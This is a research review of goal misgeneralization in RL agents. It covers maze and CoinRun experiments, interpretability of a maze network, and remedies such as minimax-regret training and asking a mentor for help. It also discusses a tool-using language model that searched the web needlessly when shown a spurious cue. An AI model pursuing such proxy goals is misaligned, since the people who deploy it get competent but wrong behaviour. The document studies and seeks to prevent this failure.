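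Another possible test is whether an agent's choices fit together. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, with 100 trials for each pair. If an agent's preferences are coherent, a single score for each object should predict its choices:

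P(A over B) = σ(score_A − score_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were correct 89.73% of the time. Training had not required this consistency, since each of these agents had only seen one object at a time.

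The result counts against the idea that agents behave erratically in new situations. It doesn't refute the view that goal misgeneralization is only shortcut learning, because an agent that scored objects by adding points for redness and for being a cross would also have coherent preferences. Brown and Young explain the choices partly by the value agents attach to particular colours and shapes. Coherent choices and new routes to the chosen object would together be stronger evidence of a goal than either alone.

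### Tool-using language models in 2026

The question has become more practical now that developers use RL to train language models to search the web and run code. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in models trained this way entirely in terms of shortcuts and spurious correlations. It cites Geirhos and colleagues, but neither of the original papers on goal misgeneralization.

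Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which usually called for a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually called for code. In each experiment, they added an irrelevant cue to one of the two sets. In one experiment, they added a label resembling a web index entry to the factual questions. They then added the same label to mathematics problems and counted how often the model searched the web.

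On a set of school-level problems, the model searched 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% without it. Its accuracy hardly changed (83.0% with the label and 84.4% without), so checking only final answers would have missed the problem. With a different cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, accuracy on the same problems fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

Yang and colleagues attached cues that suggested programming to the mathematics problems in training, but these did not cause a comparable increase in needless code. The model had improved steadily on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics. When the researchers swapped the cues between the two sets, programming cues on the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on the mathematics problems had no meaningful effect. The researchers conclude that shortcuts form only around a tool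 the model has learned to use well, and that they are much stronger when the cue suggests that tool. They trained each version only once, so the pattern needs replication.

This resembles Langosco and colleagues' condition for goal misgeneralization, that an agent must first acquire robust skills. The behaviour also resembles that of Gopher, the language model that asked its user pointless questions before doing simple sums. Shah and colleagues classified Gopher's questions as goal misgeneralization, while Yang and colleagues classify needless web searches as a shortcut.

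They almost eliminated the needless searches by deducting half a point for every tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The original reward had depended only on the final answer, so one could argue that the problem was partly the reward, which left out the preference against wasted searches, and not purely goal misgeneralization.

This paper shows that, four years after the ICML paper, researchers could study an RL-trained agent that competently did the wrong thing and not cite the literature on goal misgeneralization. A single paper can't establish which vocabulary dominates research on tool-using models, and in the same year Brown and Young used the language of goals throughout. They gave the multi-stage training of leading AI systems as a reason for their work, although their own agents only navigated mazes.

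## What did replications and follow-up experiments find?

The weakest of the four demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues involved an agent that seemed to prefer colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), two researchers at the University of Bath, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They got the same result but came to doubt what it meant.

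The researchers first reran the original experiment, and agents trained on a yellow line again reliably chose a yellow gem over a red line. But they noticed that the agents often could not see the line. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent, so in the largest mazes an object fills only a few pixels. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished completely in about half and the gem in about 20%. Because agents cannot reject a line they cannot see, the original figure of 89% for the gem probably overstates their preference for it.

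Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler maze. It was always five squares by five, with no dead ends. Its lines and gems had pure colours and stayed visible when the image was shrunk. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so the researchers could train hundreds of agents and vary only the random seed. The seed set both the network's starting weights and its training levels.

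The researchers plotted each agent on two axes, one for how often it reached a particular object first and one for the average length of its episodes, a measure of competence. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, and one that moved at random took about 96. The plot let the researchers pick out agents that stayed competent but differed in what they pursued. *2-D Robustness* had proposed a similar two-axis approach in 2019.

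### What the network sees

In the first test, most of the 100 agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went for the gem. If the agents had simply been pursuing yellow things, a green line should have attracted them no more than a red one.

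The explanation lies in how a computer stores colour. An image reaches the network as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects therefore look like this in the two grids that matter:

| Object | Red grid | Green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | A line | A line |
| Yellow gem | A gem | A gem |
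| Red line | A line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | A line |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either grid, and the reward favours neither. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem and seems to choose by colour. To the same agent, a green line looks identical to the yellow line from training, so it goes to the line and seems to choose by shape.

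To check this account, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the account is right, agents that favour the green line over the red line should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They generally did, but the relationship was less robust than the researchers had expected. The regression had an R² of 0.56, so one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape as well as colour.

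Another result does not fit this account well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the goal appeared only in the red grid. A yellow line looks identical to the training goal in that grid, so the agents should have chosen it over a red gem, but about half chose the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this. The extra green in the yellow line may have made the agents less likely to choose it, since they also seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook them for walls.

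With the original textured backgrounds, most seeds produced agents that preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the 2022 finding was not the chance result of one training run. When the line was green or the backgrounds were black, however, retraining with a new seed could reverse the preference. D'Amour and colleagues had seen retrained image and language models vary in the same way, and the Bath paper presents its agents as another case of underspecification.

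### One agent in 512

The researchers also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and testing each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines used a single grid. A third seemed to have circular preferences, choosing cyan over yellow, yellow over purple, and purple over cyan, but the margins were so small that the researchers attributed the pattern to chance.

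Anyone who searches 512 agents on that many measures will find some oddities, so the individual cases matter little. More importantly, the agents all went through the same training procedure and differed only in their seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that each training run of a frontier model costs too much for anyone to repeat such a search. They warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold for the next model from the same procedure.

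They also concede that their maze may have been too simple for agents to learn to generalize meaningfully, and they expect that more complex agents would show a real preference between colour and shape. Langosco and colleagues had argued that goal misgeneralization requires varied training. Simplifying the maze made it practical to train 1,000 agents, but may also have removed some of the goal misgeneralization.

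### Inside the maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had already trained, each with the cheese confined to a different-sized region in the top right corner. For the network they chose, the cheese had appeared anywhere in the top right five-by-five squares, so the network had to find the cheese within that region, not just head for the corner, to earn its reward.

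They tested the network in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others, and in a few it stopped short of both. "The mouse ignores the cheese" is therefore not a fair description of this network, though it is of the one trained with the cheese in a single corner square.

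The network's choices were partly predictable. Mini and colleagues predicted whether it would reach the cheese using the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were correct 82.4% of the time. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese would have been correct 71.4% of the time, so using the distances eliminated more than a third of the errors. The straight-line distance from the fork improved the predictions even after they accounted for the number of steps. An ideal agent would consider only the steps, because each one delays the reward, but this network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even if walls made the path long.

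This is relevant to the hard-to-explain mixture of goals that Dorn and colleagues reported the same year, in a simple environment where a designer could specify some goals to the agent but not others. For the maze network, the three distances are the kind of subtle feature they were looking for, though the distances did not predict 17.6% of the outcomes. The two studies were independent of each other, but both had close ties to the original team, since David Krueger co-wrote both the 2022 paper and the study by Dorn and colleagues.

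Mini and colleagues then looked for where the network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through its layers, the network has 128 internal maps, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these maps, the high numbers moved when the cheese moved. The researchers replaced these 11 maps with copies from other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. The maps therefore mostly carry information about the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

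Raising one number in one of the network's internal maps often sent the mouse to the corresponding place in the maze, past the real cheese. This worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the cheese worked better than any edit to the maps, so the network probably has other ways of locating it.

### Removing a desire or hiding the cheese

A second intervention shows how hard it is to separate wanting from seeing. Mini and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity A with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without. They called the difference the cheese vector:

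cheese vector = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

They then subtracted this vector from the network's activity at every step of a run. Across 100 mazes, this made the network much less likely to turn toward the cheese. Adding the vector did not make it more likely to do so, and subtracting the vector often produced the same behaviour as taking the cheese out of the maze. The vector also worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Mini and colleagues concluded that the subtraction probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location, rather than removing a desire for cheese, although the effects differed in a few mazes.

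The 11 maps raise the same problem. Mini and colleagues call them representations of a goal, but they could simply record where the cheese is, and later layers could use that record to choose a move. Editing the maps could then change where the agent goes without changing its goal, so the edits are compatible with either description. But under both descriptions, the rest of the network must convert a marked location into a route through an unfamiliar maze, which a fixed habit could not do.

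The mouse's attraction to the corner is harder to explain as a matter of perception. The researchers made a second vector by comparing a maze with a version in which the mouse could get further into the top right. Adding this vector drew the mouse more strongly to the corner. Subtracting it had no clear effect, which is odd if the vector measures how much the corner attracts the network.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Trim and Grayston, 2024) examined the corner more directly, using the same network in handmade mazes. In a maze without cheese, the network moved up with more than 80% probability. This could have reflected a tendency to go up or a tendency to head for the corner. Trim and Grayston therefore built a maze in which going left led toward the corner and going up did not, and the network went left with 96% probability. This suggests that the network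 was heading for the corner, although the result covers only a single decision in a single maze.

They also considered whether the mouse might be going to the corner as a stage on the way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should turn back toward cheese in the bottom left. Instead, it moved down with a probability of about 51% and left, toward the cheese, with less than 10%. So the network did not seem to be heading for the corner in order to reach the cheese.

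Their account of how the network represents the cheese is less convincing. They could not find a single internal map in the early layers that picked out the cheese, and they suggested that the network might have learned to ignore it. But when they grouped pixels by their values across all the maps in the first layer, the cheese stood out. Together with the 11 maps that Mini and colleagues found deeper in the network, this suggests that the network did encode the cheese, but across several maps.

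### Goals left over from earlier training

The agents in these experiments each trained on one task. Brown and Young, whose evidence for coherent preferences is relevant to the shortcut debate, also studied agents that learned one goal and then another. They trained 12 agents to reach one coloured shape each, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal. This made 108 agents, counting the originals. They trained another 190 agents with distracting objects in some of the mazes, for a total of 298.

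The 276 test pairs included a colour and two shapes that had never been part of any agent's goal. The 89.73% accuracy in predicting choices is an average over the larger set of agents. It excludes pairs where an agent's rates of choosing the two objects differed by less than ten percentage points, so it shows only that the agents' clear preferences were consistent. Agents did not necessarily have a clear preference in every pair, and they typically did not pursue most of the objects at all.

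On average, agents trained in two stages continued to favour features of their first goal. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond in the first stage and a cross in the second. It still favoured blue things and diamonds after the second stage, which never rewarded either.

Early goals could also prevent new ones from forming. When an agent that had learned to reach a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, but its preference for crosses remained much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the cross. The first agent could already find the cross by its colour, so learning the shape would have earned it little extra reward.

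The original demonstrations did not explore this source of unintended goals. The blue diamond was an intended goal in the first stage, and the reward in the second stage was also correct. The unwanted preference came from the training history, so someone who inspected only the final reward and mazes could not have anticipated it.

### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young call their method for predicting such preferences latent policy gradients. It replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. If φ lists an object's features as ones and zeros, the value of the object to the agent is

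v = φ · Sw

and the agent's chance of going to the object when it is alone in the maze is p = σ(v), where σ is again the logistic function. The matrix S is the same for every agent. It determines how quickly each feature gains value, and how far training on one feature changes the value of others.

The method then simulates training. Starting from the same initial w for every agent, it adjusts w in small steps to increase

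J = p + τh(p)

for the training goal. Here h(p) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and τ sets how much unpredictability counts. Without the second term, v would keep growing forever. With it, the adjustment stops when v reaches 1/τ. For a second goal, the method carries on from the w that the first goal left behind.

The simulation reproduces both effects. When the model trains on a red cross after a red diamond, v starts high because of the red, so the adjustment soon stops and the cross gains little value. When it trains on a cross after a blue diamond, mainly the values of the cross's features change, so blue keeps most of its value. Psychologists call the first effect blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after one signal learns little about a second signal that accompanies it.

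Brown and Young fitted 57 settings, shared by all 298 agents, and measured how far the predicted choices were from the real ones. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Latent policy gradients, using only the last goal | 0.204 |
| Latent policy gradients, ignoring the order of goals | 0.153 |
| Latent policy gradients, full version | 0.151 |

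The predictions get much worse when the method ignores the first goal, which supports the claim that early goals persist. They barely change when it ignores the order of the goals, so order has a small effect overall, though it can matter a good deal when two goals share a colour or shape. When Brown and Young fitted the method only to agents with one goal, it still did fairly well on agents with two, with an error of 0.185.

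The main weakness is that each agent was trained from a single random seed. The Bath experiments showed that a new seed can reverse a preference. Averages over many agents should still hold, but an individual result, such as the one for the agent with the blue diamond, might change if that agent were retrained with a new seed.

### Why shape won in 2026

On average, shape guided Brown and Young's agents more than colour did, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues found in 2022. Brown and Young attribute this to their use of a convolutional network, the standard design for images, because earlier work had found that such networks tend to classify by shape. But Langosco and colleagues also used a convolutional network, as did Ramanauskas and Şimşek, so the design alone cannot explain the reversal.

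Object size is a more likely explanation. Brown and Young drew each object on a 16-by-16-pixel square, which is enough to tell a cross from a ring. In the largest of the original mazes, any object that was visible covered only one to four pixels, too few to show much shape, so colour was often the only information left.

Size is not the whole explanation either, because shapes were visible in the small Bath maze and most agents there still chose the yellow gem over the red line. In that test, changing the line from yellow to red erased it from one of the two grids the agent might be using, while changing it to a gem erased nothing, so the comparison was biased toward colour. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single grid, so their comparisons avoided this bias but could have had others. On a white floor, for example, a red cross and a blue cross would look identical in the green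 grid, and an agent that relied on that grid would follow shape without having learned to disregard colour.

The average also hides a lot of variation. In the fitted model, the cross has a strength of 8.9 and the ring and plus about 6.1 each, compared with 4.8 for blue and 4.5 for red. But the diamond has only 3.5, less than red or blue. An agent trained on a red cross mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on a red diamond mostly pursued red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, has a strength of 1.6, which lowers the average for colour. With more diamonds and no black objects, the same experiment might have found that colour mattered more. Neither result would be good evidence of a general rule about what RL agents prefer.

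### What is left of the word "goal"

The colour experiments mostly support the explanation that the agents' behaviour was an accident of perception. "This agent prefers yellow things" described the original test well, but it wrongly predicted what many agents would do once the line turned green. For those agents, "This agent looks for lines in the green grid" correctly predicts both results. Looking for those lines is still a goal in the behavioural sense, and an agent that pursues it will still go to the wrong object, but a person watching the agent would be unlikely to think of it.

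The choice between the cheese and the corner looks more like a preference. The maze network detects the cheese and often goes to it, but in other mazes it passes the cheese and navigates to the corner. It has at least two goals, and which one prevails depends on distances that have little to do with the reward. Mini and colleagues accordingly write of "multiple, context-dependent goals". Brown and Young's agents can similarly be described as having a value for each colour and shape rather than pursuing a single object.

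This is a problem for the definition Langosco and colleagues adopted, which depends on the observer's list of possible goals. A sensible list for the colour experiment would include "reach the yellow object" and "reach the line". It would probably not include "reach whatever is bright in the green grid", which Ramanauskas and Şimşek arrived at only after they changed the line's colour and saw the agents behave differently from one another.

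## Did the test environments become a benchmark for training methods?

A benchmark lets researchers test different ideas on the same problem. It needs tasks that anyone can run, an agreed measure of success, scores that can be compared across papers, and users with no stake in the original claim. Procgen meets these criteria. By May 2026, its code repository had 1,161 stars and developers had copied it 220 times, according to ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source software. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), a paper on learning from human demonstrations, calls Procgen "a popular benchmark".

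Langosco and colleagues published the environments for their altered games, in a package called procgenAISC, and the code that trained the agents. This was everything other researchers needed to use the games as a benchmark too. Several groups used them to test remedies, but they scored the remedies in different ways and compared their results only with their own baselines. Most of these groups were motivated by concern about misaligned goals.

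### Running the code

The software was awkward to use. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), a student's account of a project for an AI alignment course, describes "laborious dependency issues" and a lack of documentation on how the altered package differed from the original. The student wanted to recreate the tree-chopping experiment by Shah and colleagues, who confirmed that they had not released its code. The student then built a similar game on top of Procgen and began training an agent in it, but did not get as far as testing for goal misgeneralization.

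More experienced researchers often replaced the games. Ramanauskas and Şimşek released the code for their own, simpler maze, and Shah and colleagues modified CoinRun. Mini and colleagues reused the trained maze networks, but to study their internals rather than to test a way of training better ones. These choices were all reasonable for understanding the failure, but they meant that the number of slightly different tasks grew faster than the number of results on any one of them.

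### Learning which reward was meant

Both original papers had already reduced the failure by varying the coin's position in training. The company Aligned AI tested a remedy for cases where the altered levels give the agent no reward. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, as Langosco and colleagues had done. They then used their method, ACE, to find other goals that would fit the same training.

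The ACE agent explored 50 altered levels without reward, moving mainly to the right, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. The method compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could then look at a typical image for each candidate and choose the coin. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on altered levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

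The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels with randomly placed coins:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| A script that moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose between them | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result a more than fourfold improvement because they measure each agent's lead over the script. The gain over the standard agent is about 12.6 percentage points. They also show a level in which the ACE agent turns back for a coin while the standard agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall. This example is better evidence of a changed goal than the average.

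According to the abstract, ACE uses no new reward information in the new environment. The game gave it none, but in the best result a person supplied the one fact that training had not settled. Nobody had to name the proxy in advance, but the method needed levels where the proxy fails and a person able to recognise the right answer. ACE is also proprietary, so other researchers could not easily rerun it or compare it with their own methods on the same levels.

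In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Barj and Sautory tried to replace that person with a language model. They used the maze in which the cheese appears only within a region at the top right, and varied the region's size. After two-thirds of an agent's 75 million training steps, they paused training, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and samples of the agent's behaviour, and asked how the training set-up might cause the agent to generalize badly. In 80% of their queries, the model's answer included the fact that the agent could not distinguish the cheese from its location.

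Barj and Sautory assumed that a designer might be unable to train the agent with the cheese elsewhere, which would be the obvious fix, or might have no reward function for the new mazes. They instead collected 158 runs of the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, and had GPT-4 judge which run was better in each of 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 chose the second run in 56% of pairs, so they presented every pair in both orders. They trained a network to learn a reward function from these judgements, then finished training the agent in the original, restricted mazes with the learned reward in place of the game's.

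The agent did better than the ordinary agent on test mazes for seven of the region sizes and matched it for three others. The largest gain came at size 4. The agent gained nothing at size 1 because the cheese was always in the corner square, so the penalty for going to the corner without finding cheese never applied. The method therefore works only if training already includes some cases where the proxy fails, and it gives those cases more weight.

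GPT-4's correct diagnosis does not show that it would notice a proxy nobody had written about. The maze experiment had been public since 2021, so GPT-4's training data might have included a description of it.

### Asking a mentor for help

Another approach leaves the agent's goal unchanged and has the agent hand over control when something looks unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun levels where the coin had been moved. They trained one agent on ordinary CoinRun and a second, the expert, on levels with randomly placed coins. During testing, the ordinary agent could ask for help at any time step, and the expert would choose that one move. They ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the average reward at each rate of asking.

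Five of the methods had the agent ask for help when it was uncertain about its next move, for example when the probability of its most likely move fell below a threshold taken from ordinary levels. All five scored higher than the agent did without help, even when it rarely asked. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. It rarely asked when it came across a coin in the middle of a level, which was what differed from training.

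The researchers then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which learns a compact region containing the training observations and flags observations that fall far outside it. They gave it either the raw image or the features from the second-to-last layer of the agent's network. The detector did better with the features, but they found no correlation between the coin appearing in the middle and the agent asking for help.

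Asking the expert for help at random beat all the uncertainty-based methods and did about as well as the anomaly detector. Asking improved the score largely because the expert played some of the game, and random requests put the expert in control earlier. None of these methods gave the agent the intended goal, and none reliably detected that the agent's goal had stopped working.

To estimate how much the timing of requests for help could improve, the researchers trained two more systems directly on the altered levels to decide when the expert should take over. This would be unrealistic in practice, but it gives an upper reference point. The system that received the image handed control to the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The system that received only the agent's internal features did so 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without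 one. It tended to hand over control near ledges, where coins often were. Both systems scored much higher than the earlier methods.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The critic's estimates in the original experiment hardly changed when a coin was in view, which also suggests this. But the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained collected the coin more often than an agent unable to see the coin would have, so something in its network must have responded to the coin.

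The two findings come from different agents, so both could be correct. The evidence from the ledges is also indirect, because a system that can score well by detecting ledges would gain little from using whatever faint information about the coin its features contain. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict from those features whether a coin is on the screen. For now, the evidence fits a weak response to the coin better than no response at all.

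### Why a high average can hide the wrong goal

The most developed remedy is a change in what training tries to achieve. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues compared the usual objective, the highest average return, with one that minimises the worst-case regret. Regret is the best return achievable in an environment minus the return the policy achieves there. For a policy π in a level θ, where V is the expected return,

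G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Suppose that an agent trains on mazes in which finding the cheese pays 1 and anything else pays 0. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of the mazes and elsewhere in 1%. A policy that always goes to the corner, and never happens on the cheese elsewhere, averages

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

A policy that always finds the cheese earns an average reward of 1. If training only gets within 0.01 of the best average, it could produce either that policy or the one that goes to the corner. If the cheese is never in the corner after deployment, the corner policy would earn nothing.

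Now suppose that an algorithm, called an adversary, selects the training levels with the highest regret. The corner policy has a regret of 0 in 99% of the mazes and 1 in the other 1%, so the adversary selects only that 1%. The corner policy then has a regret of 1 while the cheese-seeking policy still has 0, so the difference is now larger than an error of 0.01.

The theorems generalize this example. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one, and C-distinguishing if some policy best for the proxy loses more than C of the true return. They assume that a proportion α of the training levels and a larger proportion β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. They also assume that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds some policy within ε of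 the best value of its objective.

The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, training for the average could return a policy that is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls short of the best true return by more than βC. As in the example, this is possible because the policy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and therefore at most α on average, which is a loss that training tolerates. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on which goals the network learns more easily, which is outside the theorem's scope by design.

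The second theorem concerns a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum:

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

Here Λ is any mixture of levels the adversary might choose. Such a policy comes within ε of the best true return in deployment, whatever α and β are. Because the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy does as well as possible on every level, so the minimum on the right is zero. The adversary could have chosen the deployment mixture, so regret there can't exceed ε.

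A worst-case score would not give the same protection. If a wall cuts off the cheese, every policy scores zero, so an adversary that seeks low scores could keep choosing that maze without teaching the agent anything. Regret in that maze is also zero, because no policy could do better, so an adversary that seeks high regret would choose other mazes.

### What the guarantee assumes

The designer does not have to know what the proxy is, which is an advantage over moving the coin by hand. The guarantee holds only if the adversary can produce levels that expose the proxy, including the kinds that the agent will face in deployment, and the reward is correct in those levels. The basic theorem also assumes that the policy sees the whole level and that the adversary finds the worst mixture exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues derive weaker bounds for policies that see only part of the level and for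 imperfect adversaries.

These conditions are easy to meet in a maze, where a program can put cheese on any square and the reward remains obvious. They are much harder to meet for a system that would behave badly only in a situation its designers can't create. Its regret would be zero throughout training. The theorem does not cover that case, which most worries alignment researchers.

The second theorem would also rule out an agent that falls into pits, since dying in a level that another policy could complete also produces regret. It is a general result about robustness, and protection against wrong goals follows from it. The training methods also came from robustness research, and researchers had promoted them as ways to learn from less experience and make skills more robust. Ngo and colleagues had argued that making skills more robust might do nothing about a wrong goal, or might make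 things worse. On this analysis, whether a method helps depends on whether it can find levels where a skilled agent with a wrong goal scores low.

### Three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in new environments instead of reusing the Procgen games, because they wanted finer control over how levels were generated. In one, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese is on a dish in most training levels but away from it in testing. The third is a version of Keys and Chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones.

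The baseline, domain randomization, draws training levels from a fixed mixture. The researchers compared it with two existing methods that approximate a regret-seeking adversary. Robust prioritized level replay (PLR⊥) samples levels from the same mixture, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret for training. ACCEL also creates new levels by making small random edits to existing ones. In the main experiments, none of these edits could turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

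Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. A practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved there. The researchers also tried an "oracle" that solved each level with a graph algorithm, as a stand-in for possible better estimates in the future.

Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10% of training levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The researchers confirmed that the failing agents did well by the proxy reward in the test levels, so their low scores came from pursuing the wrong goal, not from a loss of skill.

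When distinguishing levels made up 1% of the mixture, both regret-based methods succeeded in the corner task with either estimate. ACCEL with the oracle avoided goal misgeneralization in all three environments at every positive proportion tested, down to one level in 100,000. When the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, PLR⊥ had none to keep. ACCEL could still succeed, but only in a separate experiment where its edits could create them.

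ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests when it used the practical estimate of regret, and did worse than domain randomization. Levels with only three chests offer few chances to score well by luck. If the agent has never done well in such a level, its best past return is low, so its estimated regret is also low, even though a better policy would earn far more. The adversary then passes over levels where true regret is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that current methods do not always find the minimax regret policy, and identify better regret estimates as a priority.

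A gap between theory and practice remains because the strongest results depended on an algorithm that could already solve each level. A designer who had such an algorithm for a real task might not need to train an agent. These experiments are still the best test of a remedy so far, because they varied how rare the revealing cases were and measured both what the failing agents pursued and how badly they scored.

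### Different scores under different rules

A reader can't rank these remedies. Each group measured its gain against its own baseline, and the groups allowed their agents different kinds of access to the altered levels:

| Work | Task | Access to altered levels | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | CoinRun | Exploration without reward, then one human choice | Share of levels in which the agent got the coin |
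| Barj and Sautory | Maze | GPT-4's judgements of 158 runs | Average test reward |
| Trinh and colleagues | CoinRun | Moves from an expert trained on them | Average reward at each rate of asking |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Three new gridworlds | A varying share of training levels, with the true reward | Average return on distinguishing levels |

Even the two groups that used the moved coin reported results that do not match the original ones. Armstrong and colleagues note that their standard agent's score is "quite different" from the one in the 2022 paper. One of that paper's authors confirmed to them that the original team had used a different baseline, but considered Armstrong and colleagues' scoring reasonable. The original baseline counted coins an agent would hit without seeing them, while the baseline used by Armstrong and colleagues counted coins collected by a simple script.

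*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally defined goal-directed behaviour but not what counts as low reward. Regret would provide a natural reference value, because it measures an agent's score against the best possible score in the level. But regret would be the same for an agent that dies and one that runs past the coin, so a benchmark would also need to report the return under the proxy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did.

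Brown and Young have since released the data from their 298 agents, along with a fixed measure of error, and invited others to improve on their results. This resembles a benchmark more than anything in the earlier work does. However, the task is to use an agent's training history to predict which goals it will acquire, not to train an agent that acquires the right one.

### Robustness researchers kept the ordinary games

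Researchers outside this small group continued to use Procgen as they had before. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) proposed improving generalization by training agents partly on imagined experience. It trained on 200 levels of each game and tested on the full range. It describes CoinRun as a "left-to-right platformer", which is accurate for the ordinary game. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* used the ordinary versions of Maze and Heist, which Langosco and colleagues had adapted along with CoinRun.

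The clearest case is the US Army Research Lab's *Procgen OOD Benchmark*, which extends all 16 Procgen games. Its developers object that ordinary Procgen draws its training and test levels from the same distribution and gives researchers no direct way to control what changes between them. Moving the coin in CoinRun had addressed the same limitation. The new software lets researchers withhold certain backgrounds, player images, enemy images or platform difficulties during training and introduce them in testing. It has no setting for the coin's position, and its documentation doesn't mention goal misgeneralization. An agent that only runs to the right could do well on all of its CoinRun tests if it coped with the new scenery and obstacles.

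The developers built their out-of-distribution version of Procgen from the original code, although another had been available since 2021. They may not have known about it, or may have considered changes in appearance and difficulty more relevant to robots that train in simulation.

The work on asking for help did produce a true benchmark. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduced YRC-Bench, which tests how well an agent decides when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. It has 19 environments, 11 of them from Procgen, and a common measure. Each step the expert takes reduces the agent's reward by a fraction α of the average reward per step, and the agent's overall score is the area under the curve of its return as α varies. None of the 23 methods compared came first in more than three environments, and asking for help at random again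 did surprisingly well.

YRC-Bench, which all four mentor study authors worked on, runs on the procgenAISC package. But it trains its Procgen agents on easy levels and tests them on hard ones, without including the moved coin. Danesh and colleagues describe procgenAISC as a version of Procgen compatible with "asynchronous actor-critic algorithms", although the "AISC" in its name almost certainly stands for AI Safety Camp.

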